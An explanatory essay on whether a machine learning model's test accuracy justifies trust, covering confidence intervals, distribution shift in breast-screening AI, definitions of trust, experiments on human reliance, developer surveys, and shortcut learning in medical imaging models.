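# Whether accuracy is enough to trust a machine learning model

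## What do accuracy and trust mean, and why might one produce the other?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. To build a model that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), developers collect many images for which doctors already know whether the woman had cancer. They then train the model by running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The usual argument for relying on the finished model is its accuracy, the share of cases in a given set for which its output is correct. Hospitals, companies and regulators have to decide whether to depend on such models, and researchers disagree about whether high accuracy is reason enough.

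High accuracy on the training examples means little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can store the answers. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training, called the test set or held-out data, and use the finished model's score on them to estimate how well it will do on new cases of the same kind. These scores can now be very high. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models with tools for searching the web and running code) 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the right final answer on 49 of them, an accuracy of 98%.

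### What a test score estimates

An estimate has to be an estimate of something. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the test questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and that what we want to know is the model's average over that whole population. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the typical size of the chance error in the score, its standard error, is

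√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy on the test set and n is the number of cases in it. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh draws, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population figure. Take a model that is right on 950 of 1,000 random cases. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.0069, so the interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. Since n sits under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

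The formula is unreliable on small test sets. For 49 right answers out of 50, it gives an upper limit of nearly 102%, which is impossible. The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent draws. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the theorem often miss the true value when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. An exact calculation gives a range of about 89% to nearly 100% for the physics agent's accuracy, so the agent could still fail one such problem in ten.

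A large test set can also give a less precise estimate of accuracy than its size suggests. Miller examines one with 2,500 school mathematics questions, which are 250 questions translated into several languages. A model that fails a question in one language is more likely to fail it in the others. Once Miller allowed for this, the standard error for a real model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. It tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

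All of this concerns chance in which cases are drawn, and it doesn't help if they are drawn from the wrong population. Statisticians call the population of cases, with the frequency of each kind, a distribution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on all the similar questions the test might have included. Even the second, broader measure covers only similar questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test cases, so both sets come from the same distribution. The split does not ensure that later cases will come from that distribution too.

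The physics problems show how hard it can be to say what population a test represents. Chandra and colleagues invited experts they knew, and they acknowledge that this partly shaped the mix of topics. Some fields also yield hard calculations with checkable answers more readily than others; quantum field theory supplied seven problems and particle physics two. The 98% therefore applies to problems gathered this way, not to theoretical physics as a whole. They also say that in theoretical physics a well-posed calculation comes late in the work, after somebody has found the right question.

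A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and those in its training and test data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that affected Google's mammography system, which scores each woman's images and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on images from around 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before. But the clinics had newer scanners, the human readers had become more sparing with recalls, and the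 mix of patients had changed, so the old threshold was too low.

### An average can mislead on the right population too

Suppose the test cases do come from the right distribution, and 1% of the patients in it are ill. A model that outputs "healthy" for everybody is then 99% accurate but useless, since it misses every patient it was meant to find. A larger test set would only measure this uninformative number more precisely.

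This is close to the normal situation in screening. In the part of Kelly and colleagues' study that used past images, 113,972 of the 115,973 women had no cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because the count of cancers includes those found only later, up to the next screening round. Overall accuracy can be calculated from these figures.

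| | Accuracy | Cancers flagged, of 2,001 | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no cancer" | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |
| First human reader | 94.3% | about 870 | about 5,500 |
| AI system | 93.6% | about 1,080 | about 6,500 |

Ranking the three by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by cancers found. Doctors and patients have to judge whether finding some 200 more cancers is worth about 1,000 more needless recalls, and accuracy cannot help them because it counts both kinds of error equally.

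Overall accuracy can hide a real improvement in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the sensitivity of screening from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% with and without it. At roughly eight cancers per 1,000 women, that gain raises overall accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. This is why screening studies report sensitivity and specificity.

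### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what people feel about a thing and what they do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Trust is an attitude, here a person's willingness to depend on a model for a stated task, while reliance is observable behaviour, such as adopting the model's answer. A clerk may rely on software without trusting it much because their employer requires it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students described low trust in AI but high reliance on it. They described the reverse for human teaching staff, whom they thought more credible but found socially harder to approach. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer use from a trust questionnaire, or trust from frequent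 use. Neither measure shows whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance.

Philosophers often define trust differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring, for example, has not betrayed anybody. On that view, people who speak of trusting a model may be speaking loosely, or may mean that they trust the people who built it. But the entry also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, and this description applies to models without any assumption about motives. It is also useful because nobody can answer "can we trust this model?" without first specifying what the model is being trusted to do.

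Hospitals and regulators care whether trust in a model is warranted, that is, whether evidence supports the belief that the model will do the stated task in the conditions of use. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is the model's ability to do what people count on it to do. They call trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether a user's trust would fall if someone secretly made the model worse. A fall would show that the trust depended on the model's ability. Trust that came from an attractive screen design would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

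Accuracy might produce the right kind of trust because a test score is a track record. We trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses without following the reasoning behind each one, and a test score is a similar record for a model. If the model gets worse, its score drops, so trust based on the score depends on how good the model is. Jacovi and colleagues add that this is really trust in the evaluation. For it to be justified, the labels must be correct and the cases representative, conditions must change little between the test and the use, and a good score must mean that the model can do the job. The London threshold failed because conditions changed, and the model that always outputs "healthy" scores well because the measure is bad.

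### One case or all of them

What trust means also depends on who is asking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A user, such as a doctor with one patient, must decide whether to trust a prediction. An auditor, meaning anyone who must judge a model for others, such as a regulator or a hospital buyer, must decide whether to trust the model.

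Suppose a clinic runs 200 patients a day through a model that is 95% accurate. An auditor can expect about ten errors a day and compare them with the errors the current staff make. A doctor needs to know whether the model is wrong about a particular patient, which the average accuracy doesn't show. Jacovi and colleagues extend this point with a model that is right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance, but is right far more often for one recognisable group of people than for the rest. A user who knows this has good reason to accept the output for members of that group. The model's stated confidence would serve the same purpose if it matched how often the model is right, a property called calibration. The auditor doesn't have to judge individual cases, but does have to vouch for how the model will perform on patients nobody has seen yet.

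### Lipton's question

Many researchers had said that understanding a model was necessary for trusting it. In a paper on why people want models they can understand, Lipton asked what "trust" meant in this claim. If it means only expecting the model to perform well, then high enough accuracy is enough for trust, and understanding the model adds nothing.

The argument is hard to fault if trust means only that, but Lipton lists other things people might mean by it. Someone may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose, but that feeling gives an auditor no evidence for or against the model. A more important sense of trust is confidence that the model will meet the real objectives in the real setting, where these differ from the ones in training. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. We might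 trust its forecasts to be accurate and still not trust it to account for racial bias in the records it learned from, or for the way its forecasts send ever more patrols to the same neighbourhoods and so lead to ever more arrests there.

Trust may also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Two models might each be wrong on 5% of cases. One fails only where human experts also fail, so handing control to it adds no errors. The other fails on cases that any expert would get right, so a human supervisor would always be worth having. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, but one could measure the difference by running the experts and the models on the same cases and counting the errors that only the models make.

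### Trust as a contract

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns this into a definition, as part of an argument that people need not understand a model's workings in order to trust it. Following Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as trust that a model will keep to a contract, and writes the contract as three items:

C = (P, T, S)

P is the distribution of cases on which the model has to perform. T is a set of tasks, each of them something that a computer can calculate from the model's behaviour on those cases, such as its error rate or the gap in error rates between two groups of people. S is the standard of success, a rule that takes the results and returns 1 if they are good enough and 0 if they are not. The trustworthiness of a model f is then

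Pr( S(f, T, P) = 1 | B )

or in words, the probability that the model will meet the standard, given the evidence B about how it behaves. The probability is a subjective one. A developer and a hospital buyer who have seen different evidence can reasonably arrive at different values for the same model.

Most of Lipton's senses of trust fit this scheme. Concern about the real setting belongs in P, and concern about bias or about which cases go wrong belongs in T and S. But it is doubtful whether people can always write down what they want. Lipton thought the demand for understandable models arises exactly where they cannot, and gave ethics and legality as examples. Shen concedes that moral requirements are hard to express as calculations, but would rather work on expressing them than give up trying.

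Shen also distinguishes two situations an assessor may be in. If the assessor has plenty of cases from the contract's distribution and the tasks are clear, they can run the model on those cases and estimate the answer, with error bars like those above. If not, they have to infer it from the model's behaviour on other cases. People often mistake the second situation for the first. Early medical models did well on held-out patients from hospital A, and people concluded that they would do well at hospital B, although the evidence supported a conclusion about hospital A only.

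In the London trial, for example, Kelly and colleagues had written down a standard, and one of their targets was that the AI's recall rate should exceed the first human reader's by no more than two percentage points. The gap was one point on older images from five services, but 7.5 and 7 points at the two clinics in 2023. After the team reset the threshold, the gaps at the clinics were 2 and 5.3 points. The task and the standard stayed the same throughout, and only the distribution changed.

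In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021) list the points where trust in an analysis can break down, and the first is this step from the data at hand to decisions at other places and times. A test set has its own distribution, task and measure, and each may differ from the one in the contract. Accuracy on that set belongs in B, as one piece of evidence among others. When is it good evidence that the model will meet the contract?

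## Do people trust a model more when it is more accurate?

Accuracy can be a sound basis for trust only if people rely more on models that are right more often. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether they do in three experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Participants predicted the outcomes of real speed dates. For each one, they read about a person, what that person valued in a partner and how they had rated their date, and guessed whether the person wanted to see the date again. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

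Yin and colleagues measured trust in three ways. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which a participant's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed their answer to match the model's. Somebody who disagrees on 8 of 20 dates and switches on 2 of them has an agreement fraction of 70% and a switch fraction of 25%. Both fractions measure reliance, because they record what people do. The third measure is a rating from 1 to 10 that participants gave of their own trust at the end.

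### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged forty dates. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and gave the rest no figure. The figures were true, because the team had built four models with those scores on held-out data. All four made the same predictions for the forty dates, so everybody got the same advice. After twenty dates, each participant saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then judged the other twenty.

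Before the score screen, people followed the model more often if they had been told it was highly accurate. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between participants in the switch fraction and 3.6% in the agreement fraction. Nearly all of this effect came from the difference between people who had been told 90% or 95% and everyone else; a figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an agreement fraction of about 75% without a figure and 80% with a high one. After the score screen, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in the switch fraction and 0.7% in the agreement fraction. Self-reported trust followed the same pattern. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, but a result from such small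 stakes is weak evidence of how doctors or judges behave.

Yin and colleagues then told 757 new participants that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and chose dates on which it would score either 100% or 55%. Among people who saw it score 100%, those told 90% still followed it more than those told 60%. Among people who saw it score 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect. Those told 90% had good reason to think the figure did not apply to the cases in front of them, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries.

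A score of 80% is much less informative, because 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The stated accuracy came from far more cases, so people should still have relied mostly on it, provided that those cases were like the ones they saw. According to Yin and colleagues, people's preference for what they have observed themselves protects them when the test data do not resemble the cases in use, but it can also lead them to reject an accurate model after a short unlucky run.

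The third experiment isolated the effect of observed accuracy. Its 1,042 participants were told the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty dates. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the last twenty. The model's earlier score significantly affected how often people followed it, whichever figure they had been told. The stated figure also had an effect, even among people who had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect they could detect this effect here because the stated figures were further apart than the 60% and 90% they had compared before.

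Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted if it would fall when somebody secretly made the model worse. The third experiment suggests that it would fall, as long as people see how the model actually scores. Before the score screen, participants had little information about the model's accuracy except the stated figure, and a false figure would probably have raised their reliance as much as a true one.

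People also look at the wrong things when they choose between models they have never used. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, who showed people pairs of invented models for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant.

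### People compare the model with themselves

In the first experiment, all ten groups followed the model more after the score screen, including people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Those people should have followed it less if they were checking its record against the stated figure. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model.

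The best evidence that people compare the model's accuracy with their own comes from those who scored between the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Someone might hear that the model was 60% accurate, score 70% themselves, and then see that the model had scored 80%. These people tended to follow the model more afterwards, as we would expect if they were making this comparison. However, people who were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and scored even lower themselves did not follow it significantly more, perhaps because the gap between 90% and 55% had put them off. Yin and colleagues explored these explanations after running the experiments, so the comparison with oneself is plausible but untested.

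Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the model will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. A person who always defers to the model will be right 80% of the time, while one who defers in a random 30% of disagreements will be right only 66% of the time. People who don't know their own accuracy can't tell how much more often they would be right if they always deferred.

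He and colleagues ran an experiment without this comparison. 281 participants approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. One group saw only the advice, another was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third got that figure with an analogy, such as that a five-day weather forecast is about as reliable. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they relied on the system. On average, participants got 52% of the loans right, but they could have got seven of the ten right by always following the system's advice.

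The analogies did not help. People who knew the subject of their analogy well said they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it any more appropriately. The analogy group was right 48% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the advice and 55% for those who saw the accuracy figure without an analogy. In a follow-up with 248 people, reliance was much the same whichever analogy they saw. He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own skill with loans, but they did not measure this or test whether people understood the figure. Their result is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had no clear effect either.

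If people judge a model against themselves, skilled people should be harder to impress. A survey by the software company JetBrains, described in IT之家's Chinese news report *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), is consistent with this. Among programmers with one or two years' experience, 60% rated AI's solutions above their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience. JetBrains asked for opinions and did not compare the actual programs.

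### Confidence in a single prediction

A model may provide a confidence level for each prediction as well as its overall accuracy. That confidence could help a doctor decide about a single patient. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed them the model's confidence in every prediction. The confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its accuracy on the first twenty dates was 55% or 95%.

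The table gives the effects on the last twenty dates, after people had seen the model's score. Each number is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Compared with a lower value | Belief that predictions are right | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
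| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, uncertain |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it did not make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two possible explanations. People may act on a prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold, or participants may have used the confidence number as a starting point when they had to state their belief as a number.

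Each participant saw either high confidence throughout or low confidence throughout, so the experiment also couldn't test whether one person follows the same model more when its confidence is high than when it is low. A doctor would want to know this. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people did follow the model more when its confidence was high.

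A confidence number is only useful if the model is calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people notice. They reduced the average gap between a rain forecasting model's stated probabilities and the real frequencies from about nine percentage points to less than one, while its accuracy stayed near 80%. Participants saw twenty forecasts and their outcomes, and said each time how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event. They trusted the calibrated model no more than the original, and their choices followed both models' forecasts about equally closely. The results were similar for a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay loans. Participants gave a lower trust rating only when the researchers made the outcomes random. But each version had 30 or 35 participants, too few to reveal a modest difference.

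Nizri and colleagues found that people's choices followed a model's forecasts more closely when it reported deliberately distorted probabilities than when it reported calibrated ones. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a reported 90% as though it were 80%, a system can report 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. However, anyone who takes the reported number literally will think the model is right more often than it is.

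### Seeing a model make mistakes

People sometimes reject a model they know has a better record than humans. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Mary Dzindolet, Berkeley Dietvorst and their teams in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed human predictions. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's team later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. In an experiment with a simulated factory line, Kun Yu and colleagues found that people's trust settled at a level matching the system's accuracy, but that failures affected trust more than successes did.

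Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people trusted predictions about song popularity and romantic matches more when they thought an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had made them. The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement.

These findings are compatible because Logg's participants were reacting to the source of the advice, and Dietvorst's to an error they had seen. A person could start out with too much faith in an algorithm and lose too much of it after the first mistake. The speed-dating participants learned that the model had got four of twenty dates wrong, and followed it more afterwards. But they saw only the total, not the individual mistakes, and they saw it next to their own score, which was usually worse.

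Outside experiments, people are seldom shown a model's accuracy, so they have to estimate it from the outputs they remember. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tested how well people do this. Participants checked a system's outputs in three rounds and estimated its accuracy, which was always 80%, after each round. Their estimates fell between the first and last rounds when 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. They rose when 144 others checked whether a system had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and also among 94 students who saw the passages in varied orders.

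Honeycutt and colleagues think that a missed face is an obvious and memorable error. The text system also listed the words behind each choice, and people may have come to accept its reasoning as they thought about which words mattered. This explanation is uncertain because the tasks differed in other ways, such as the number of items per round. In an earlier version of the photograph experiment, people who corrected the system's errors by hand trusted it less than people who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant in the enlarged version. The evidence for the drift in the estimates is stronger, and it means that experience with a model can change how accurate people think it is even when its accuracy stays the same.

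### A more accurate update can make a team worse

People who work with a model for a long time also learn where it tends to go wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin, citing Gagan Bansal and colleagues, note that trust depends on whether an updated model is compatible with people's experience of the old one. An update can make a model more accurate but make the person and model together less accurate.

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with a model's help, and 20 of them show a metal implant. The model is right on all 80 ordinary scans but on only 5 of those with implants. The doctor has noticed this, so they accept the model's answer on ordinary scans and read the others unaided, getting 18 of the 20 right. The hospital then installs a new model that is right on 72 ordinary scans and 18 with implants, but the doctor still accepts the model's answer on ordinary scans and reads the others unaided.

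| | Model alone | Ordinary scans (doctor accepts the model) | Implant scans (doctor decides) | Doctor and model together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 98 of 100 |
| New model | 90 of 100 | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 of 100 |

The team's accuracy has fallen by eight points although the model's has risen by five. Warning the doctor would not fully solve the problem. The doctor could once tell which answers to check by looking for the implant, but nothing marks the eight new errors, which are on ordinary scans. If the doctor reads every scan unaided and is right on 90% of them, the team's accuracy is still only 90%. The two models' accuracy figures, 85% and 90%, don't show that the new model fails on eight scans that the old one got right. The hospital could find this out before installing the new model by running both on the same scans.

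### What surveys show

Surveys cover far more people and uses than these experiments, but they record only what people say they would do. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked 1,397 American adults in March to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of low trust in AI.

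The 14% do seem to be giving up accuracy, but the 81% may not be, because a human and an AI that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. That depends on how the human uses the advice. In He and colleagues' study, the system was right on 70% of loans, but participants, who had the final say, were right on 52%.

The same pollsters asked people how often they could trust information from AI. According to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026), 22% answered "most" or "almost all" of the time in April 2025, and 21% did in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Only the rise in use exceeds the poll's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

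Programmers' reported trust in AI fell as their use of it grew. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In it, 29% trusted the accuracy of AI, down from 40% in previous years, although 80% of developers now used AI tools. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives 33% and 43% for the same survey, a similar fall. The most common frustration, which 45% named, was AI answers that are almost right.

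Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports on the next edition, which Stack Overflow published in October 2026 with 30,903 responses. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily check its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. These answers concern trust under particular conditions, so they do not show whether the 29% has gone up or down. They suggest that many programmers base their trust more on being able to check each answer than on the tool's general record.

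The respondents were volunteers, and Our World in Data warns that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its site as a source of answers that humans have verified.

These surveys cannot show why people trust AI or stop trusting it. The pollsters did not measure how accurate the respondents' tools were, so they cannot relate trust to accuracy. Stack Overflow blames the fall in trust on almost-right answers, but the share of users who trust AI can fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 60 programmers in a company use AI and 24 of them, or 40%, trust it. A year later, 20 colleagues who don't trust it start using it because their manager insists. Now 24 of the 80 users, or 30%, trust it.

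In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. These figures don't show whether daily use increased people's trust or people who distrusted AI used it less. Yin and colleagues could separate cause from effect because they randomly assigned the accuracy figure each participant saw.

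## How can a model score well by using the wrong patterns?

People rely more on a model when they think it is accurate, but a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with its task. A spurious correlation is a link between something irrelevant and the right answer that holds in the data but may not hold elsewhere. When a model has learned to use one, researchers call it a shortcut. Training and test cases usually come from the same source, so a shortcut raises the test score too.

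### Two hospitals

Suppose developers train a model to detect a lung disease on X-rays from hospital A, where half the patients are ill. The true sign of the disease is a shadow on the lung, and its presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases. One of the hospital's scanners also prints a small mark in the corner of its images. Doctors send most of the patients they think are ill to that scanner, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The mark and the sign are independent given the diagnosis, which means that among ill patients the sign is equally common with and without the mark, and the same goes for healthy patients. Of 2,000 patients at hospital A, we would expect these numbers:

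| | Sign right | Sign wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark right | 1,615 | 285 | 1,900 |
| Mark wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The mark and the sign disagree for 370 patients, and the mark is right for 285 of them, or 77%. When they agree, it doesn't matter which one a model follows. The best rule at hospital A is therefore to follow the mark every time, which is right for 95% of patients. A model that uses only the sign is right for 85%.

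At hospital B, the scanners print the mark on a random half of the images. The model that follows the mark is right for only 50% of patients there, no better than guessing, while the model that uses the sign is still right for 85%. A developer who chose by test score would have picked the model that does worse at hospital B. With 2,000 test cases, the margin of error on each score is less than two percentage points, which is too small for bad luck to explain the mistake.

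Nothing went wrong in the training either, because at hospital A the mark is the better guide to the known answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately produced a shortcut in the same way, by training a model on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Even at hospital A, though, the mark is of little use to doctors, because it mostly reflects what they already suspected.

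Many real models combine several features into a score for each patient instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers often judge these models by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A model that weighs the mark and the sign in the best way for hospital A has an AUC of 0.98 there and 0.68 at hospital B. A model that uses only the sign has an AUC of 0.85 at both, so relying on the mark as well makes the model much worse at hospital B, though still better than guessing.

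### Chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found much the same thing in real hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

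The model's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because, in the mixture, the hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicts whether the patient has pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. A second model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

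Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
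| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the usual test and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence that the model relied on the hospital than the original drop was, because the drop could have had other causes, such as differences in how the hospitals labelled their X-rays. Indiana also had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% interval around 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

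The team's single-hospital models did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. Their training data contained no differences between hospitals that they could use, but there can be similar differences within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a model made no errors in 6,254 images when distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

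Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such models relied on features unrelated to the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built and examined hundreds of versions. The models did well on held-out images from the original collections but worse on images from a new hospital system.

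The way researchers had collected the images made this almost inevitable. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that COVID-19 status can be perfectly associated with the source of the data. In the hospital example, the mark at hospital A would match the diagnosis in every case, so a model could classify every training image correctly by following the mark. Janizek said that existing techniques for weakening shortcuts do not work in that situation.

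### Tissue slides

More recent work has looked for hospital shortcuts in pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Many AI tools for this start from a pathology foundation model, a large model trained on millions of tissue images. It turns an image into a list of numbers that describes it, and a hospital or company can then train a small classifier on those numbers to make a particular diagnosis.

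Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, and these differences affect the numbers a model produces from a slide. *PathoROB*, a set of tests introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), measures the size of this effect. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that helped develop the tests, the researchers could identify a slide's hospital with 88–98% accuracy using only the numbers from current models. In one example, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the training data had linked with healthy tissue.

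*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models could match a tissue image to another of the same class rather than one of a different class. On one large collection, pathology models were right 63–69% of the time when the images came from one institution, but only 18–44% when the correct match came from another. Guessing between two images would be right 50% of the time, so this suggests that image features specific to the hospital often affected the models' choices more than the tissue class did. General-purpose language models that accept images lost less accuracy.

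Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tried to remove information about the hospital from the output of eleven image models while keeping information about the disease, by adding a small trainable layer to each model. One classifier predicted the disease from the layer's output and another predicted the hospital. Training adjusted the layer to reduce the first classifier's errors and increase the second's. Accuracy at picking the right hospital out of four fell from 57–92% to 18–48%, depending on the model, while accuracy on the disease never fell by more than one percentage point. With a model called UNI, hospital accuracy fell from 78% to 22% and disease accuracy stayed at 93%, so an auditor who saw only the disease accuracy could not tell whether the model had the added layer.

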